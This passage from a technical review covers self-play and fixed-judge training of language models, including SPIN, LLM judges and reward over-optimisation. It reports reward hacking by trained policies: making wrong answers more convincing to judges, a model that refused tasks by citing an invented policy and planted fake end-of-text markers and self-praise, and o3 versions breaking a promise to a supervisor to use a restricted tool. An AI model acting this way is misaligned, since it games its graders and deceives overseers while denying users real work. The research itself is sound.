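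Even a curriculum that works as intended may not help if the tasks are already suitable. In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, Allen and Stäblein trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles that it partly wrote itself. One version of the proposer drifted towards puzzles that were too easy, and another towards puzzles that were too hard. After they fixed a bug that had deprived the proposer of reward, the difficulty was about right, but the model solved 45.5% of test puzzles on the first try, compared with 54.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This student project is weak evidence because it used only 50 test puzzles and one run per version, but it shows how easily such a loop can fail without anyone noticing.

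In principle, an exact checker does not limit what a model can discover, because it can accept a proof that no person has thought of. In December 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology, by giving a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one such space is enough to refute the conjecture and that Lean accepted the central theorem. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, adds that OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which had a Lean version at the time. The result is evidence of what an exact checker allows, but it does not show what self-play can achieve, because it is unknown whether self-play had any part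 in training the model.

### Pretraining on invented programs

All these systems start from a model already trained on a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random weights instead. One network, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can in principle run any program. Each program outputs a string of bytes, and a second network, the learner, predicts each byte from the ones before it. The score is the probability the learner gave to the actual next byte, so no one has to write an answer key. No task is invalid, because every string of instructions runs.

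The trouble with ambiguous questions returns in another form, because nothing is harder to predict than random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for difficulty, but a program can always raise its difficulty by mixing in random bytes. They chose a reward that compares two directions instead. One is the direction in which the new output would push the learner's weights, and the other is the direction in which those weights have moved over the second half of training so far. In symbols,

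reward = |Σ Pⱼ gⱼ dⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the weights j, gⱼ is the slope of the learner's error on the new output, dⱼ is the weight's recent movement, and Pⱼ is the size of step that the training algorithm would take. An output that the learner has mastered gives slopes near zero. Random bytes give slopes unrelated to what the learner has been picking up. Both earn little.

Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, although no such data had ever updated its weights. Its error fell predictably with the amount of computation C, following

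error = E + A × C^(−α).

If α were 0.1, for instance, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor E. Except for DNA, the fitted exponents were comparable to those for models trained directly on natural data, so the error above the floor fell at a similar rate. The floor itself is higher because, by the data processing inequality, the learner cannot learn the facts in the text however much computation it uses.

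Performance improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution than when the generator produced them. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had produced all of these by round 512. Data from a hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

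In another test, Cowsik and colleagues trained new, small learners on programs collected up to different points in the generator's training. Later collections had higher epiplexity, meaning more learnable structure, and learners trained on them predicted real data better. Liu, Qi and colleagues argued that a loop needs this steady growth but didn't find it in their own.

The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is too early to say whether the trend holds at useful sizes. The loop also wasn't completely closed, because the researchers chose training settings by how well the learner predicted real text and DNA, and picked the reward after trying several at small scale.

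### What the checker leaves unscored

Python compares outputs, so a tangled program and a clear one get the same reward if both pass. Zhao and colleagues tried a standard measure of code maintainability, but only to encourage the proposer to write more complex programs. Their loop did not reward the solver for writing code that a person could later read or change.

Lean likewise gives no more credit for an important theorem than for a pointless one. Hubert and colleagues subtract one point for each step in a proof, which favours short proofs but not important results. Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 automatically translated problems and discarded about a third, which a language model had classified as unprovable because of translation errors. AlphaProof can practise on mistranslated statements, but a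 proof of one doesn't answer the original question.

There is no exact test of how interesting a theorem is, although *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) addresses the problem of learning one. Bailey and colleagues' guide, a language model, scores something close to interest. During a long trial run, they read invented theorems, noted the flaws and instructed the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The guide's scores therefore partly reflect their own taste. They expect that harder problems will need a guide that learns during training which practice theorems helped.

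## Self-play fine-tuning against a fixed set of human examples

No program can check an essay or a piece of advice, but there are large collections of good examples. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used such a collection as the judge. Their method, SPIN, trains a model to prefer the collection's answers to its own.

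### One round of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning that it has learned to predict the example answers word by word. At the start of each round, the current model π_t writes its own answer y′ to every question in the collection. The new model π then trains on pairs made up of the example answer y and the old model's answer y′. It minimises the average of

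log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = λ log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − λ log [π(y′)/π_t(y′)].

At the start of a round, π equals π_t, so d is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If λ = 0.1 and training makes the example answer ten times more likely and the old answer ten times less likely, d rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

This is the DPO loss with the human example always chosen and the model's own answer always rejected. Ordinary DPO needs someone to decide which answer is better, whereas SPIN assumes that the human example is. Each round of SPIN also generates new answers and updates the reference copy.

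Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. One player looks for a function f that scores the human examples high and the old model's answers low. The other looks for a policy that scores well on f, with a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from the old model π_t. The best such policy is proportional to π_t(y) exp(f(y)/λ), by the earlier endpoint formula. Solving for f and dropping a constant gives f(y) = λ log [π(y)/π_t(y)]. Fitting the scoring function therefore also produces the new policy, so one network can play both parts and only the examples stay fixed.

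### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that training stops if and only if the policy matches the distribution of the example answers. It assumes that some setting of the network's weights can reproduce that distribution exactly, and that the loss is a convex, decreasing function of d with a negative slope at zero, such as log(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose first that the model already matches the examples. Then y and y′ are draws from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If a change to the policy gives d for a pair in one order, it gives −d in the other. Because the loss is convex, its average over d and −d is at least its value at zero, so no change to the policy can lower the average loss.

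If the model's distribution differs from the examples' distribution, switching to the latter lowers the loss for a small enough λ, so the current policy isn't the best one. This is because, as λ rises from zero, the loss after the switch initially falls at a rate of half the sum of the KL divergences in each direction between the two distributions, and that sum is positive whenever they differ.

Training might still never get there. For the loss above, Chen and colleagues also work out the exact best policy in each round:

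π_(t+1)(y) is proportional to π_t(y) × [π_data(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/λ),

where π_data is the distribution of the examples. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first appears in 50% of the examples but 60% of the model's answers. With λ = 2, one round brings the model to 55%, and with λ = 1 it reaches 50% exactly. With λ = 0.1, however, the model overshoots to about 2.5%, and the next round overshoots even further the other way. By this formula, repeated rounds approach the target only if λ is above one half. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their training, so their runs probably stayed stable because each round stopped well short of the exact optimum.

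*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN belongs to an older family of methods, in which a policy learns to imitate an expert by producing outputs that a scoring function can't distinguish from the expert's. The paper proves convergence for a version with bounded scores, but only for the average of the policies over all rounds. SPIN's scores are unbounded, and developers use the last policy rather than the average.

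Imitation is therefore the goal, even if training falls short of it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes SPIN as recovering a "demonstration-level policy". If 70% of the examples are correct, a model that matches them is correct 70% of the time. A model that starts at 40% can gain 30 points, but one that starts at 80% would get worse as it approached the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples caps performance.

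### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 conversations. They sampled 50,000 questions from the same collection and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also reused the model's answers from the previous round.

The self-play fine-tuning paper calls the example answers human, but they came from UltraChat conversations generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. Self-play in this experiment could therefore at best match the writing of another language model.

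They tested the model on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects):

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
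| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| More supervised training | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

Another pass of supervised training over the full collection made the model slightly worse. DPO used about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN used none of these pairs and overtook DPO in the second round. The preference data still helped when added later, since applying DPO after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average to 64.05.

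New answers mattered too: training for longer on the first round's pairs never reached the second round's score.

The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they had cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both adjustments make the model change less, so the experiment can't show how much of the levelling off came from the data.

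### Learning more from the same examples

Supervised fine-tuning and SPIN have the same ideal endpoint, since both losses are lowest when the model matches the human examples. SPIN could still improve the model because supervised training hadn't reached that endpoint. Supervised training uses only the good answers, while SPIN also compares them with the model's current answers, so its updates can target the model's present mistakes.

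One prompt in the paper asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The starting model gave exact percentages, apparently invented. The example answer acknowledged a lack of access to current data, then described the main options in general terms. After one round of SPIN, the model answered in much the same way as the example. The collection already included this kind of answer, which may help explain the 11-point gain on TruthfulQA.

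Most of the 12-point gain in mathematics may be a recovery of earlier performance. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the original Mistral-7B at 37.68% on GSM8K, before any fine-tuning on conversations. If the two papers' scores are comparable, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the model's score by about 11 points, and SPIN restored them.

Neither gain shows that the model surpassed its examples, because the benchmark averages don't compare its answers with those of the models that wrote the examples.

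SPIN's advantage over supervised training also depends on the experiment. Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and tested them on four benchmarks. After three rounds, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of supervised training's for all three:

| Model | Before | Supervised training | SPIN, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
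| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

### Why later rounds can make the model worse

Other researchers who repeated SPIN found less steady progress. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, started from the same Zephyr model as the original experiment. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, used both Zephyr and a smaller Llama model. The papers used different benchmarks, so the averages are comparable only along each row:

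| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Wang and colleagues in *SPACE*, Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Wang and colleagues in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.4 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.7 | – |

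Both papers led by Wang attribute the problem to a loss that goes flat. If the model's answer is identical to the example, d is zero whatever the new policy does, so the loss provides no training signal. This is correct for identical answers, but a model can match a varied set of answers without repeating them word for word, and the loss then still favours the matching policy. It is also doubtful that the models got so close to the examples. In their Zephyr runs, Yang and colleagues found that the model's answers hardly changed after the first round and remained far from the examples in probability. They argue that this gap makes the loss small and the updates weak. That can't be the whole explanation either, because d starts each round at zero however far apart the answers are.

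A better-supported problem is that the loss depends only on how much the probability of the example answer changes relative to that of the model's own answer. If the example answer becomes half as likely and the model's own answer a quarter as likely, the loss falls even though the model has moved away from the example. The *SPACE* experiments recorded this pattern in the first round, when both kinds of answer became less likely but the model's own did so faster.

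The loss also scores an answer by how much its probability has changed, but how often the model writes that answer depends on the probability itself. If the probability of an example answer rises tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the model still writes it far less often than an answer with a probability of one in a thousand. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* found such a mismatch between score and probability in nearly half the samples.

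Several methods address these problems without new outside information. *SPACE* trains the model to classify each answer separately as a human example or its own output, so the example's score has to rise in absolute terms. At best, the model still ends up matching the distribution of the examples. Mistral-7B's average score rose in each of five rounds, from 48.4 to 52.4. An earlier attempt, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), replaced the reference copy with a blend of the previous model and the original one.

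*Triplets Better Than Pairs* presents T-SPIN, which drops the reference copy from the loss and adds a third answer, written by the original model. The new model is trained to score the human example above its latest answer, and its latest answer above the original model's. After five rounds on 50,000 examples, T-SPIN averaged 43.5 over ten benchmarks, compared with 42.0 for supervised training on all 200,000 and a peak of 41.1 for plain SPIN. But almost 90% of T-SPIN's gain over the starting model came from two benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the starting model had scored 2.8% on it. T-SPIN seems to have improved the model's use of its existing abilities more than it broadly increased them.

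### Adding a signal about quality

SPIN rejects the model's answer because the model wrote it, even if the answer is good. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text good and all model text bad teaches a scoring function to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. It therefore counts the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's final answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The final answer used for this check still comes from the expert examples. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also relies on examples alone, but trains a separate critic that reasons about which answer came from the expert.

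Spreadsheet formulas can be checked more directly, by running them. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but plain SPIN penalises whichever one isn't in the example. Another example may use the other form, so the two updates work against each other. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) runs the model's formula and the example's, then compares the results. A wrong result counts fully against the model's formula, while a correct result in a different form counts at most a quarter as much. With a Llama model and about 70,000 question–formula pairs, it produced the right result 87.1% of the time, 6.0 points more than supervised training, though gains diminished after the third or fourth round.

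Running the formulas removes many unfair penalties, but the example still determines which result counts as correct. If the example is wrong, a correct formula is marked as an error. A wrong formula can also pass by coincidence, since the check uses only one table. For example, MAX(A1:A5) and A5 give the same result whenever the last number is the largest.

Yang and colleagues go further and sometimes prefer the model's answer to the human example. Their method, DNPO, begins with one ordinary round of SPIN. It then trains on whichever answer GPT-4o-mini, a stronger language model, scores higher, and adds adjustable noise to keep the updates from stalling. In each round, GPT-4o-mini rated around 30% of the model's answers as at least as good as the human examples. With DNPO, the Zephyr model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 61.2, while with plain SPIN it fell back to about where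 it had started.

With this signal, the model can do more than imitate the examples, but it can also learn GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. In one example, the prompt contains tasting notes for a wine and a request to describe its wooden box. The SPIN model replied that it didn't have those details. The DNPO model described a hinged lid, a felt lining and a size of about 14 by 9 by 4 inches, none of which was in the prompt. Yang and colleagues present this as a case where DNPO did better, although SPIN had taught the model to avoid the same kind of invention in the Southampton example.

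DNPO still scored higher than SPIN on TruthfulQA, so invention may not have increased overall. GPT-4o-mini also preferred DNPO's answers to SPIN's by 57.5% to 28.1% in the last round, but this is weak evidence of quality because the same model had chosen the winning answers during training. The benchmarks are a better check, and DNPO's gain on them is smaller.

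## A frozen language model as judge

A language model can grade an essay or a piece of advice without examples to compare it with. If its weights and instructions stay the same throughout training, it is a fixed judge in the strict sense. But it usually has no answer key, so it accepts answers that look correct, including some that are wrong.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Let A be the policy's accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers, its true-positive rate, and a share f of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate. Then

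acceptance rate = A × t + (1 − A) × f.

Subtracting A gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × (1 − t).

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers it rejects. Since f can't exceed 1 and the second term is never negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − A.

Zhou, whose model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics, gives the figures needed to work this through. Before training, the model, Qwen3-4B, got 20.9% of the test questions right. As a judge of its own answers, it accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate was therefore

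0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716.

So the gap was already 51 points before any self-play, and it could grow to 79.

This judge was somewhat useful at the start. Among the answers it accepted, 28% were correct (0.201/0.716), compared with 21% of all answers, so a policy that learned to write only answers the judge accepted, in the same proportions, would have gained seven percentage points of accuracy. But the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer a correct answer, which scores 0.964 on average, over a wrong answer that always passes, which scores 1.

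The limit of 1 − A, which Zhou calls a falsifiable bound, is just arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. It could fail only if A were measured before training and accuracy then fell. The bound is still useful for showing how much room a policy has to exploit its judge, though not whether it will.

### What self-play did to the wrong answers

In each round of Zhou's main experiment, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge scored them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. The policy had to reply in a short fixed format with its thinking mode off, which deliberately kept its accuracy low. An exact-match check against the answer key measured accuracy on 1,319 separate questions. Neither the judge nor the training process used this check.

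After training, acceptance averaged 93.8% over three runs, and accuracy was 20.2%. The gap between them had grown by about 23 points, slightly more than acceptance had risen. In longer, five-round runs, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Zhou describes one model that both answers and judges, but doesn't specify whether the judge in later rounds used the original weights or the updated ones. If it used the updated weights, which it shared with the policy, training may simply have made it more lenient.

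In a separate measurement, Zhou froze the original model and had it judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but they had become more convincing to the fixed judge. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before.

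Models that had no part in the training also missed the same errors. For this table, Zhou used the run with the mildest results. The last two columns give the judge's discrimination, which is the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | After (%) | Discrimination, before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
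| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65 | 91 | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 38 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44 | 55 | 31 | 9 |

Zhou describes this as a blind spot that the judges share. The rise in every row is evidence for this, since nobody had trained the policy against Llama or Gemma. The failure of the three-judge panel is weaker evidence. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, but they would have accepted about 497 even if their mistakes had been unrelated. The panel failed mostly because each judge was lenient.

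Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge alone. This is a cleaner test of a fixed judge because the two models share no weights. The gap after training was 40 points, give or take 9. Based on Llama's acceptance rates in the table, the gap was probably about 30 points before training, so the policy seems to have exploited this judge much less than it exploited its own model.

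Zhou tested whether the training method was at fault by rewarding exact matches with the answer key and keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't change. Rewarding the judge's verdict had raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so the judge caused the inflation. But even correct labels added only 3 points in this set-up, so flat accuracy under the judge is poor evidence that a longer or better-designed run couldn't have improved the model.

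### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if uncertain, barely helped. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer gave about the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

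A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed 1 − s, where s is its accuracy on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them when it worked alone, so the limit is about 7%. This limit, unlike the one on the gap, doesn't depend on how often the policy is wrong.

When this stricter verdict was the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy still didn't improve.

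The remedy is less general than it looks from these numbers. The same model got 93% of problems right as a judge and 21% as a policy, because the policy had to answer without reasoning. The judge was therefore almost an answer key, but it couldn't be one for a policy working at the limit of its ability. Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement that Zhou credits to independence. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the model that solved the problems first had 2,048 and could reason.

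Having the judge solve the problem first can make results worse if the judge is too weak. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs per problem and a judge pick the best, with hidden tests as the check. Solving the problem first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. An essay has no single answer to commit to, so Zhou suggests committing to a grading rubric instead, but hasn't tried it. Zhou treats debate, where a second model can point out errors to the judge, as a separate approach.

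### Where accuracy is high

The gap was much smaller when the policy was usually right, as the limit requires:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before (%) | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 91 |
| 8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93 |
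| 4B, school mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the third row, the judge still accepted over half of the errors, but there were few of them. A developer who moved the same policy and judge to harder problems could expect the gap to widen.

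Accuracy was also low on the programming problems, even though the policy could reason at length. Only about 30% of its programs passed the hidden tests, and the gap was 27.5 points before any optimisation. Choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16 raised the share that passed only from 27% to 29%, while the gap grew to 59 points.

Policies didn't always exploit the judge, even when it made errors they could exploit. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy. The other two runs differed only in their random seed and showed no inflation. The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers; before training, it accepted just 13% of the wrong ones. All of these models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often much larger models would find such errors.

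### The curve of over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before language models became common as judges. They used a large reward model in place of human raters because they needed far more ratings than people could provide. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model would prefer, then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the scores the large model gave their answers.

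The score from the small model kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where a sets how quickly the score climbs at first and b how quickly the small model's errors take over. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12.

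Larger reward models and more training data gave a higher peak. A KL penalty did little more than stopping early would have done. The curve has the same shape as the accuracy curve in the earlier three-answer example.

### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same kind of design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In place of human raters, gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some giving the score directly and others reasoning first. They then used the frozen Qwen3 models as judges to train policies on about 117,000 general instructions.

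With judges that didn't reason, the earlier pattern recurred. Most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. Scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their best model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing text. It then added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the text of the policy.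 They inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

By any ordinary standard, such an answer's true quality is close to zero, so the experiment's check had failed along with its judge. One reason is that the judges had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b, so the check wasn't independent. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the scores it gave rose and fell as before.

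Shared training can't be the only reason, though, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1. That model judges Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark in which systems compete against a fixed baseline. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to catch the trick, but the model still gave high scores.

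Nobody could have predicted these outcomes by testing the judges beforehand. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was about the same for all of them:

| Judge | Agreement before training the policy | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
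| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, but the policies trained against it scored far higher. Those policies had learned to write answers unlike any in the test set.

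Judges that compared two answers did no better. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the policy's other answers, which is the self-play set-up that is supposed to find an equilibrium of the judge's preferences. The policy trained with a reasoning judge scored close to OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard-V2. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, praise for themselves, and extra requirements that it attributed to the user and had met. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers, it penalised the other answer for missing those requirements.

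### Language Self-Play

In these experiments the questions came from a fixed list. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct played both a proposer that wrote instructions and a solver that followed them. A frozen reward model scored the answers. The solver's reward was its score, and the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score on that instruction.

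Python can reject a broken program before training, but no comparable filter exists for open-ended instructions. The game also rewards the proposer for any instruction that leads to low scores, whether it is usefully hard or impossible to answer well. Kuba and colleagues relied partly on a KL penalty to keep the instructions meaningful.

Even so, some runs degenerated. With one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that made sense. The researchers therefore added a second reward, for which a frozen copy of the original model rated each exchange on a seven-point checklist, with points for a clear instruction and a helpful response. Both players received this rating on top of their usual reward, so the proposer now got a higher reward for instructions that the solver could answer well.

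The baseline for both versions was ordinary reinforcement learning on human-style instructions from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. Ties count separately, so a model identical to the original would win about a third of the time.

| Training | Starting from the original model (% won) | Starting from the Alpaca-trained model (% won) |
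|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Alpaca | 40.9 | – |
| Self-play, game reward only | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Self-play, with quality rating | 40.6 | 43.1 |

Starting from the original model, self-play did about as well as training on data, which is a good result for a model that wrote all its own instructions. The results in the second column are less clear. Self-play made the Alpaca-trained model slightly worse without the quality rating, but improved it by 2.2 points with the rating, or around 18 more wins on the benchmark's 805 questions. About 14 of those wins came from Vicuna, a group of 80 conversational questions similar in style to the proposer's. Performance fell on another group, Koala.

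The loop is "data-free" only in the sense that nobody supplied instructions. The reward model had already learned from a large set of preferences, and the solver's gains depended on that information. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's judgments limits what the solver can achieve.

They also found that, under every training method, rewards from the OpenAssistant model rose without improving AlpacaEval scores, whereas a newer reward model, Skywork, proved reliable. The choice of judge therefore matters, but because AlpacaEval scores informed that choice, the benchmark is no longer a fully held-out check.

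The quality rating didn't stop the instructions from becoming extreme. After 500 rounds, the proposer asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver said this might be impossible but offered a design anyway, and it put the pressure at that depth at roughly 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. Neither judge could check the solver's figure except against its own knowledge. Kuba and colleagues report that training with the quality rating could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but that doesn't mean the model would keep improving.

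### Does this training teach models to seek reward?

A policy can exploit a judge without representing that a judge exists. The policy that answered in Python may simply have been reinforced because Python scored well. A more worrying possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Replacing the judge removes the benefit if a policy has learned only one judge's quirks, but a reward-seeking policy could work out what the new judge rewards.

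A model that aims to do the task and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so they are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those two preferences swapped. If each copy's behaviour shifts towards what its grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward.

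They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | When the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
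| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. On questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the later versions also followed the grader over users or developers more often. Their preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so they hadn't just become more obedient in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But a model can cheat without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will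 grade it. The policy in Zhou's main experiment learned to exploit its judge even with its reasoning suppressed, which also suggests that exploitation doesn't require explicit thought about the grader.

The endpoint formula shows how reward-seeking could spread even though no judge rewards it directly. When training changes the policy only slightly, the share s of outputs with some trait changes by approximately

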